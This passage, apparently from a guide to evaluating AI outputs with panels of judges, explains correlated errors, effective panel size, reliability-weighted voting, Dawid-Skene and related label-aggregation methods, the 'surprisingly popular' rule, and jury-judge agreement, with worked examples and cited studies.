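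r = (b − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

If two judges each miss 20 items out of 100 and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same four items on average. If they both miss the same nine, the correlation between their errors (r) is about 0.31.

A rough way to see what this does to a panel is to count each right verdict as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and look at how much the panel's average varies from item to item. With n independent judges, the variance of the average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one judge's verdicts. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The panel's average therefore varies as much as that of a smaller panel of independent judges, whose number is

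n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, then, nine judges count as about 2.6, and no number of them counts as more than 3.3.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three AI models that predict share prices, uses a model in which the chance of a correct verdict varies between items according to a beta distribution. Under this model, if nine judges are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation (r) of 0.3 between judges, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 98% for nine independent judges. Adding more judges would not raise the correlated panel's accuracy above about 88%.

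If 10% of items mislead every judge, no panel deciding by majority vote can score above 90%, however large it is. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of the other items, independently of the other judges. One judge then scores 72% overall, a panel of five scores 84.8%, and a panel of nine scores 88.2%.

The errors in the last example have a correlation of about 0.29, so the effective number of judges is only 2.7 rather than nine. But three independent judges at 72% would reach only 81% by majority vote, well short of this panel's 88.2%. The formula underestimates the panel because all the shared errors fall on items where no extra vote could help. As *Unanimously Bullish* points out for three voters, pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often the majority is right. The effective number is useful as a warning, but an organiser who has gold questions should also score the majority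 vote on them directly.

A source that several judges trust can lead the whole panel into error. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are right 60% of the time on their own but copy one opinion leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, of the votes are right, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is right whenever the leader is, so the group is exactly as accurate as its leader, however many people vote. An AI assistant that every judge consults can have the same effect. If judges are right 70% of the time unaided, a large panel follows the assistant's errors once more than about 29% of the votes are copies of its answer.

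### Panels of AI judges

Researchers have measured correlated errors closely in panels of AI judges, which can answer thousands of questions at low cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had a mean error correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, 0.206, but even their unanimous verdicts carried no more evidence than about 3.5 independent votes.

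In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether another model's solution was correct, given the reference answer. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time. Each percentage is based on almost 65,000 verdicts.

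That gain of 0.06 points is about half the standard error of 0.12 points, so it could easily be chance. If the three members had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. The jury fell far short of that because the top models shared most of their mistakes. It also needed three times as many model runs as the best model alone. The share-price study is a more extreme case, with an error correlation of 0.96 among its three models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

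Voting helped in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which used AI to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings. Its three classifiers ran on the same model, but each received different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones neither of the others made, and the majority vote scored 87.7%, higher than any single classifier. Giving human judges different material to start from might also make their errors overlap less, though this experiment didn't involve human panels.

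### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Some of the best evidence on human panels comes from medicine, because a later test often shows who was right. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* summarises a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The researchers combined these existing diagnoses into groups, using the verdict of either the majority or the most confident doctor. A group could beat its best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate; otherwise, following the best doctor was better. This held for different group sizes and different levels of skill in the best doctor.

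This matches the arithmetic above, though the arithmetic assumed independent errors and the study used doctors' real ones. Since the doctors had never worked together, the study does not show what discussion would have added. The researchers recommend that hospitals use accuracy as a key criterion when pairing doctors to read the same mammogram.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues pooled physicians' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The doctors will see you now* reports an accuracy of 62.5% for individuals, 75.1% for groups of two and 85.6% for groups of nine.

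Two things probably explain the difference. The nonspecialists were still doctors or trainees, so the gap in skill may have been small. An open-ended case also has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken doctors may spread their votes across a dozen diseases while the right diagnosis appears on several lists. On a pass-or-fail question, all the mistaken judges give the same answer. An organiser may therefore get more from a group of middling judges by asking "What is wrong with this output, if anything?" than by asking only for a verdict.

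Pooling can also be worthwhile when it doesn't beat the best judge. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* reports that combining five experts cut the variation in sensitivity by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis, 54% in skin cancer diagnosis and 41% in fingerprint analysis, with similar reductions for specificity. With pooling, whether an AI system passes depends less on which experts review it.

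### When a small panel beats a large one

Condorcet's theorem gives every item the same difficulty. A 2018 paper by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos considers panels that face some easy questions and some on which most people go wrong, without knowing in advance which is which. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, gives the average accuracy of a panel of n as

e × P_n(p_E) + (1 − e) × P_n(p_D).

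Here e is the share of easy questions, p_E and p_D are one judge's accuracy on easy and difficult questions, and P_n is Condorcet's formula. A larger panel raises the first term and lowers the second. Galesic uses 81% and 41% for doctors' accuracy on easy and difficult diagnoses. If 60% of cases are easy, the formula gives these results.

| Panel size | Easy cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
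| 1 | 81.0% | 41.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 97.2% | 30.9% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 23.7% | 69.3% |

Seven is the best size here, and accuracy would fall to about 61% with a panel of 101. The first few added judges raise accuracy on easy cases a lot, but later ones raise it little and continue to lower accuracy on difficult cases.

A moderately sized panel is best when judges are right more than half the time overall and their accuracy exceeds 50% on easy questions by more than it falls below 50% on difficult ones. Galesic finds both conditions in data on elections, medicine, economics and general knowledge, and concludes that panels of five to nine can match or outperform larger groups. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, gives the range as about five to seven.

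The best panel size depends on the mixture of easy and difficult items. If only 40% of items in the example were easy, the best size would be three. Training on human approval can raise the share of difficult items, so a panel size that worked on a model's early outputs may be too large for later ones. The argument applies only to votes. Galesic notes that when the organiser averages judges' numerical scores, a larger group has a smaller error as long as it is diverse.

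Shared information can produce the same effect even when questions are not divided into easy and difficult ones. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) finds that accuracy rises steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments it models. In the others, a finite and often small group does best. The paper's explanation is that random variation sometimes keeps a small group from following a misleading cue that a large group would almost always follow.

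### Does diversity beat ability?

If judges with similar backgrounds make similar mistakes, that may be a reason to choose judges who differ and give less weight to skill. The best-known argument for doing so comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They report that a team drawn at random from a diverse population of problem solvers beats a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers are similar to one another.

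Their simulation places 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height that stands for the quality of an answer. Each solver has three step lengths, moves whenever one of them would take it to a higher point, and stops when none would. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can climb further. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual solvers. The random team did better 97.6% of the time.

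Hong and Page also published a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found it false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem in effect compares a team containing every kind of solver with a team made up of copies of the single best one. Its assumptions already guarantee that the first team always finds the best solution and that the second sometimes doesn't. It also requires an unlimited supply of identical copies, which employers don't have. Thompson argued that Hong and Page's simulation shows the benefits of randomness, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team.

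Grim and colleagues reply that the theorem is easy to repair and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. Their own objection, which is more useful for choosing judges, is that a solver who does well on one problem on a random landscape is likely to do badly on the next, so the "best" solvers are really the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over between problems, teams of experts usually beat diverse ones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

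Another reason not to apply the result to a voting panel is that everyone in the relay can see which of two points is higher, so one member's discovery helps the whole team. In a vote, a judge who is the only one to spot a flaw is outvoted. The relay better resembles a team searching a program for bugs, where anyone can confirm a bug by running the code, so there is a good case for recruiting people who search in different ways for that work. In pass-or-fail voting, differences among judges help only if they lead some judges to vote correctly on items that the others get wrong.

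### Adding or replacing a judge

*The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) shows when a newcomer improves a panel whose members vote independently. If everyone is right at least half the time, adding someone more accurate than the panel's majority vote always improves that vote. Adding someone who is only more accurate than the average member can make it worse. For example, two specialists at 95% and a novice who guesses have an average accuracy of 80%, and their majority vote is right 95% of the time. Adding someone at 85%, with a coin toss to settle ties, lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.3%.

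Adding one judge to an odd-sized panel creates ties. If the newcomer is exactly as good as the existing members, who are all equally good, a coin toss for ties leaves the panel's accuracy unchanged. It is therefore simpler to add judges two at a time. Two newcomers change a result only when the panel has split by a single vote and both side with the minority. If the existing judges all have accuracy p and the newcomers both have accuracy q, the pair helps when

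[q/(1 − q)]² > p/(1 − p).

A panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time becomes more accurate when it adds any two independent judges who are each right more than 67% of the time. If the panel's judges are each right 90% of the time, the threshold is 75%. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the panel, although the gain shrinks as the panel grows. The new judges need to be more accurate than this if they share the panel's mistakes or each other's.

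Replacing a weak judge often improves accuracy more than adding another judge. In the panel of one 90% specialist and four 60% novices, replacing one novice with a second 90% specialist raises the majority's accuracy from 78.6% to 87.7%. Replacing another novice with a third specialist raises it to 94.3%. The organiser should then remove the last two novices, because the three specialists alone would reach 97.2%. These figures again assume independent errors, and three specialists with the same training would be less accurate.

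As with numerical estimates, the most accurate candidate may not be the most useful one. Imagine two judges who have each answered 80 of 100 gold questions correctly. Both were right on 70 questions, both were wrong on 10, and they disagreed on 20. A third judge's vote matters only on those 20. One candidate scores 85% overall but gets only 10 of the 20 right, so a panel with that candidate would score 80%, no better than either original member. Another scores only 75% overall but gets 16 of the 20 right, and would raise the panel's score to 86%.

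An organiser can therefore compare candidates on the gold questions that split the current panel, as well as on their overall scores. Twenty such questions are barely enough to distinguish a score of 16 from a score of 10, so smaller differences need more questions. Candidates who learned the subject elsewhere or check outputs by another method, such as running a program instead of reading it, are worth considering. But a different background doesn't guarantee different errors, and a third judge who is right less than half the time on the disputed questions will make the panel less accurate than if a coin toss settled the first two judges' disagreements.

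## Weighting votes by reliability

An organiser who can't replace a panel's weaker judges can still give their votes less weight. The best weights are easy to calculate if the organiser knows how accurate each judge is. Otherwise, statistical methods can estimate accuracy from the votes, but these estimates can be badly wrong when judges make the same mistake.

### Weights for judges of known accuracy

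Suppose half of all items are flawed, and a judge is right with probability p on flawed and sound items alike. The judge says "flawed" with probability p if the item is flawed and 1 − p if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, that verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by p/(1 − p), and a verdict of "fine" divides them by the same number. If the judges err independently, the organiser can multiply these factors together or, equivalently, add their logarithms. Each vote therefore gets the weight

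w = ln[p/(1 − p)],

and the side with the larger total wins. This rule always picks the likelier answer given the votes, so no other rule can be right more often. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush established the result in 1982.

| Judge's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the vote | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

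A specialist who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a novice who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes six unanimous novices to outvote the specialist. If the specialist says "flawed" and two novices say "fine", the odds of a flaw are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the chance of a flaw is 80%.

In the earlier panel of one specialist and four novices, a plain majority was right on 78.6% of items. The novices' combined weight is 1.62, less than the specialist's, so the specialist always decides a weighted vote, which is right on 90% of items. The novices' votes still help show how far to trust the result. If all four agree with the specialist, the verdict is right 98% of the time, and if all four disagree, it is right 64% of the time.

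Weighting changes the outcome only when the judges' skills differ enough for a minority to outweigh a majority. If a specialist is right 80% of the time and four novices are each right 70% of the time, the specialist and one novice have a combined weight of 2.23, less than the other three novices' 2.54. The side with at least three votes therefore always wins, as in a plain majority vote, and accuracy stays at 86.3%.

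The organiser also has to estimate p, and the weights are sensitive to errors in p when it is near 100%. A judge who gets 45 of 50 gold questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 96%, which corresponds to a weight between 1.3 and 3.2. A judge who gets 20 out of 20 right would have an infinite weight and always overrule everyone else. The organiser can prevent this by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each judge's record. The perfect scorer then has 21 right out of 22 and a weight of 3.04.

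*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses weights that have upper and lower limits and include random measurement errors. It concludes that even these rough weights can make up for almost any mixture of incompetent voters in its model. An organiser can therefore use inexact weights, as long as better judges get higher ones.

### Weighing alarms and passes separately

A single accuracy figure treats a judge's alarms and passes as equally informative, and they seldom are. An alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by

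sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

and a pass multiplies them by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

If a novice has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9, the novice's alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a specialist has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the specialist's alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The novice's alarm is slightly stronger evidence because the novice raises fewer false alarms. But the specialist's pass divides the odds by 8, while the novice's divides them by only 1.8, because the novice misses half of all flaws.

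The chance of a flaw after the votes also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are flawed. If 5% are flawed, the odds of a flaw start at 1 to 19. Two alarms raise them to 5 × 4.5/19, or about 1.18, so the chance of a flaw is only 54%. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 items if the two judges err independently.

| Who raises an alarm | Flawed items | Sound items | Chance of a flaw |
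|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.5 | 19 | 54% |
| Specialist only | 22.5 | 171 | 12% |
| Novice only | 2.5 | 76 | 3% |
| Neither | 2.5 | 684 | 0.4% |

On a gold set in which half the items are flawed, two alarms would mean a 96% chance of a flaw. An organiser who applied that figure to ordinary work would greatly overestimate the chance of a flaw. Two alarms are even weaker evidence when the judges make the same mistakes. If the specialist wrongly flags every sound item that the novice wrongly flags, the number of sound items with two alarms rises from 19 to 95, and the chance of a flaw falls to 19%.

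Which items to check depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on how likely a flaw is. If missing a flaw is 20 times as bad as wasting a check, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The organiser should then check every item the specialist flags, whatever the novice says. This catches 45 of the 50 flaws and wastes 190 checks.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

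Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody has the right answers. They were working on patient records, where many entries are subject to error. Knowing either the right answers or the judges' error rates would make the other easy to estimate, so the method alternates between estimating the likely answers from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those answers.

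1. Give each item a provisional label, usually the majority verdict.
2. Treat those labels as correct and draw up each judge's error table, which shows how often the judge gives each verdict for each true answer. For pass-or-fail questions, this amounts to sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the error tables and the base rate to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle, counting an item that is 70% likely to be flawed as 0.7 of a flawed item and 0.3 of a sound one.

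The following example has ten items and five judges. F means that the judge flagged the item.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | – | F | flawed |
| 2 | F | F | – | F | F | flawed |
| 3 | F | F | F | F | – | flawed |
| 4 | F | F | – | F | – | flawed |
| 5 | F | F | – | – | – | sound |
| 6 | – | – | – | F | – | sound |
| 7 | – | – | F | – | – | sound |
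| 8 | – | – | – | – | F | sound |
| 9 | – | – | F | – | F | sound |
| 10 | – | – | – | F | – | sound |

The majority calls four items flawed and six sound. Below is each judge's accuracy against those labels, with one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one added to each judge's count.

| Judge | Flagged, of 4 "flawed" | Passed, of 6 "sound" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
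| A and B, each | 4 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| C and E, each | 2 | 4 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Item 5 is the one on which A and B lost the vote. The odds of a flaw start at 4 to 6. A's and B's alarms each multiply them by 0.83/0.25, or 3.33. C's and E's passes each multiply them by 0.8, and D's pass multiplies them by 0.53. The result is

(4/6) × 3.33² × 0.8² × 0.53 ≈ 2.5,

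so item 5 is now 72% likely to be flawed, and its label changes. The other nine keep theirs. In the next round A and B look better still, since the new label agrees with them, and the probability rises to about 88%.

The method had no information about A and B except their votes. Their verdicts fitted the provisional labels best, partly because they agreed with each other on all ten items, so the method gave them more weight. The same pattern would appear whether A and B were specialists or had copied from each other.

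Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analysed a version of the method with one accuracy figure per judge. They proved that with enough items and a suitable starting point, the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as the panel grows. When judges vary widely in skill, the rate of this fall depends on the average of (2p − 1)², where p is a judge's accuracy. This term is 0.64 for a judge who is 90% accurate, 0.04 for one who is 60% accurate and zero for one who guesses, so a 90% judge contributes as much as 16 judges at 60%.

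Dawid and Skene's method is most useful when a few good judges are mixed in with many who guess. Suppose 10 of 1,000 judges are always right and the other 990 toss coins. The majority is right only about 62% of the time, because ten good votes have little effect on the total. The method can identify the ten because they keep agreeing with one another.

Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which a plain majority does better. Half the judges are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half guess on common items and are right 80% of the time on rare ones. Suppose there are 100 judges and 10,000 items, of which 100 are rare. The method would rate the first group at about 80% and the second at about 50%, so the first group, who are guessing on the rare items, would decide them and get about half wrong. A plain majority would be right on more than 99.9% of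 both kinds. A panel that covers several subjects therefore needs separate weights for each subject, provided each has enough items to estimate them.

The calculation can also go wrong. Once a judge's estimated accuracy reaches 100%, that judge's vote overrides all the others and the estimate never changes, so Gao and Zhou keep all estimates a little below 100% and above 0%. Reversing every label and every judge's accuracy would fit the votes just as well, so they rule out the reversed version by assuming that the judges are right more than half the time on average.

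### Difficulty and other clues about the item

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every item with the same true answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, relax this with a model called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the skill of each judge. The log-odds that judge i is right about item j are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = αᵢβⱼ,

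where α is the judge's skill and β is how easy the item is. A judge with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time if the easiness is 0.25. A judge with a skill of 0 guesses on everything, and one with a negative skill tends to give the wrong answer.

In one simulation, 50 judges labelled 1,000 images. Everyone was right about the easy half. On the hard half, good judges were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and a simple majority vote 11.2%. (The paper reports 25 good judges for each bad one, but a majority would then almost never be wrong. The error rates fit only if there were 25 bad judges for each good one.) The bad judges were right 77% of the time across all images, which would give each of them a weight of 1.21, but their accuracy on the hard images, where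 their votes mattered, justified a weight of only 0.16.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked people online whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. GLAD matched the labels of two certified specialists on 78% of the photographs, while a simple majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, add a classifier, a model that predicts the answer from measurable features of the item. It learns from the estimated labels and helps to improve them in the next round. Instead of starting every item at the same base rate, the method starts each one at the classifier's prediction. The log-odds of a flaw are then the classifier's score, plus a constant, plus

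ln[sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] + ln[specificity/(1 − specificity)]

for every judge who raises an alarm. This gives the novice from the previous example a weight of 2.20 and the specialist 3.58.

They tested the method with simulated radiologists on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They evaluated the estimated labels by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless region. With two specialists and three novices, the method's AUC was 0.991, compared with 0.962 for the majority's labels. With one specialist and seven novices, it was 0.967, compared with 0.872.

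The simulated radiologists erred independently, as the method assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the gain was much smaller, with an AUC of 0.944 for the method and 0.937 for the majority vote. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists' labels are correlated, since almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer. For AI outputs, the classifier's features might include the topic, the length or the result of an automated test. If the judges all trust fluent prose, a classifier trained on their labels may learn to favour it too, and its predictions would then reinforce their mistake.

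### How much weighting gains over a majority

A simple average or majority vote is sometimes good enough. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid people online about $26 for over 21,000 labels on five language tasks, with ten labels for each item. In one task, people rated the emotions in news headlines. On average, it took four novices to match one specialist's agreement with the other specialists, though two were enough for anger and even ten were too few for fear. In another task, people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and a plain majority of ten was right 89.7% of the time. Adjusting for individual judges' biases significantly improved the labels on two of the tasks.

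On public datasets with known answers, Dawid and Skene's method usually beats a plain majority, though the gain varies widely. In one dataset, judges decide whether two listings describe the same product, with three votes on each pair. The method raises accuracy from 89.7% to 93.7%, and raises the F1 score, which balances the share of matches found against the share of claimed matches that are real, from 59% to 72%. Judges on this task are good at recognising different products, because a single discrepancy is enough to rule out a match, but they often miss true matches. An error table records these two kinds of error separately, while a single accuracy figure combines them.

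The gains are smaller on other tasks. When 20 people judge whether a post about a company is positive, accuracy rises only from 93.3% to 96.0%. When people sort websites by how adult their content is, accuracy stays at 36%. Across these and similar datasets, GLAD beats Dawid and Skene's method on only one, by less than half a point, and takes far longer to run. For numerical ratings of emotion, a plain average has done better than methods that weight the judges. An organiser should therefore test a more complicated method on gold questions before adopting it.

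Finer ratings give a weighting method more information. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each with an 11-point scale. They used two methods to predict how 19 of these people had answered from the answers of up to 20 others. One method averaged the answers and moved the result towards the usual spread of opinion. The other used a neural network trained to take account of who had given each answer.

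With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18. It needed about ten (44% fewer) with five-point answers and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. A mildly negative score from someone who usually gives very negative ones may be a good sign. Yes-or-no answers lose that information because a harsh judge's "no" looks the same as anyone else's.

Since the questions were about attitudes, the network was predicting a range of opinions rather than finding right answers. It also needed the second group's answers as training data, and these cost money to collect. The result supports asking judges for graded scores if the organiser plans to model each judge, but it doesn't show that graded scores make pass-or-fail verdicts more accurate.

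### When novices outvote the specialist

All the methods that estimate accuracy from votes assume that judges err independently of one another, given the true answer. When several judges agree more often than chance would predict, these methods can only attribute the agreement to accuracy. They therefore overrate novices who share a misconception and underrate a specialist who disagrees with them.

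Suppose one specialist and four novices check 100 of a chatbot's answers about tax. On 70 of them, each novice is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The other 30 depend on a rule that changed last year, and all four novices learned the old rule, so they are wrong every time. The specialist is right 95% of the time on both sets. Scoring each judge against the majority's labels gives the following figures.

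| | True accuracy | Weight deserved | Estimated accuracy | Weight received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 0.75 |
| Each novice | 63% | 0.53 | 93% | 2.59 |

Repeating the calculation doesn't correct this, because the novices' large weights reproduce the same labels that those weights were calculated from. When the four novices disagree with the specialist on one of the 30 answers, the method assigns a probability of over 99.9% to the novices being right. About 70% of the final labels are right. If the weights matched the judges' true reliability, the specialist would outweigh the novices whenever they disagreed, and 95% of the final labels would be right.

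The problem is hard to detect from the novices' votes alone, though there are better warning signs. If each novice were right 93% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would agree on about 75% of the answers. They actually agree on about 76%.

- A judge with strong credentials or a high gold score gets a low estimated accuracy.
- That judge's disagreements are concentrated in one topic. Here the specialist agrees with the final labels on about 95% of ordinary answers but only 5% of those about the changed rule. Someone who was just guessing would agree on about half.
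- Different starting points lead to different results. If the calculation starts from the specialist's verdicts instead of the majority's, it settles on the specialist's answers, and about a third of the labels change.

Gold questions are the most reliable remedy, but adding a few to the calculation may not be enough. Whitehill and colleagues note that a method like theirs can hold known answers fixed while it estimates the rest. Adding 20 gold questions of the same mixture to the 100 tax answers would raise the specialist's estimated accuracy only from 68% to about 73%, because the wrong labels would still outnumber the known ones. The organiser can avoid this by calculating the weights from gold questions alone. The organiser can also look up the answers to ten of the questions on which the specialist disagreed with all the other judges. If the specialist was right on nine, the estimated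 weights rank the judges in the wrong order.

Raykar and colleagues suggest including prior knowledge about a judge, which is equivalent to adding imaginary past verdicts to their record. In the tax example, crediting the specialist with 90 right verdicts out of 100 raises the specialist's estimated accuracy to 79% and weight to 1.32, but the four novices still have a combined weight of over 10. Starting the calculation from the specialist's verdicts would change the result, but the organiser would then need some other reason to believe the specialist.

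Some methods group judges who have similar error tables. *Online Label Aggregation* (2018) describes CommunityBCC, which outperforms its ungrouped predecessor when there are few votes per judge, because each judge's record helps to estimate the error tables of others in the group. Grouping can also show an organiser which judges behave as a bloc. In the tax example, the correlation between the novices' errors is about 0.73, so by the earlier formula for effective numbers, the four novices count as about 1.25 judges. But 1.25 votes at the inflated weight of 2.59 still outweigh the specialist's single vote at 0.75. Discounting the bloc works only if the accuracy figures and the correlation are measured on questions with known answers.

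A lone specialist can also be wrong. In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, people chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The novices' majority differed from the specialists' label only once, by nine votes to one. In that case the specialists' label was wrong, because the passage was about the Egyptian president and they had marked the word as meaning the head of a company.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

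Dawid and Skene's method needs many items to estimate who is reliable. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on one question and needs no record of past accuracy. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

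One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so "no" wins. When the same people are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than they predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's correct answer.

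To see why this should work, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which situation they are in, so their average prediction of the yes vote is between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%, below the prediction. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions for which ideally rational people would give identical votes with identical confidence, though the right answer is yes for one and no for the other, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

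They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. Art professionals tend to guess low because expensive works are rare, and the rule can correct this. For a work worth $100,000, one professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

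The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose share of the votes most exceeds the share judges predicted. It can't supply knowledge that no judge has, and it gives the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading. Judges can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring the predictions for accuracy to discourage this.

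It also depends on the informed minority knowing that they are a minority. Suppose three of ten judges spot a flaw in a program, and the other seven expect only 10% of the panel to flag it. If the three expect 60% to flag it, the average prediction is 25%. The actual share, 30%, is higher, so the program is judged flawed. If the three think the flaw is so obvious that 90% will flag it, the average prediction rises to 34%, and the program passes.

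On a small panel, one careless vote can have the same effect as a specialist's insight. If one of five judges flags an item and the panel predicted that 8% would, the flag is surprisingly popular at 20%, whether that judge understood something the others missed or misread the page. An organiser with only five judges could still collect predictions and treat a surprisingly popular flag as a reason to recheck the item rather than as the verdict.

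## Voting separately or discussing first

If only one judge spots a flaw, discussion lets that judge explain it to the rest of the panel, which weighting separate votes cannot do. But discussion can also spread a mistake that a judge states confidently, and it leaves the organiser with fewer independent opinions to combine. Juries are the most closely studied panels that talk before they decide.

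### What juries do with their first vote

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries had heard, about 3,500 in all. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that judge and jury agreed in 78% of these cases, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. Half a century later, *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) found 75% agreement across four courts, ranging from 64% in Washington, DC to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona. Case complexity explained little of the disagreement, but judges were willing to convict on weaker evidence than juries were.

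Judges and juries would often have agreed by chance, because both favored conviction in most cases. The judges would have convicted 83% of defendants, and the juries convicted 67%. Independent random verdicts at those rates would agree 61% of the time, compared with the observed 78%.

Agreement also doesn't show who was right. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) uses a second opinion, such as the judge's, to estimate how accurate juries are when nobody knows the correct verdicts. If judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, 78% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. If the judge is always right, the same agreement rate means that the jury is right 78% of the time.

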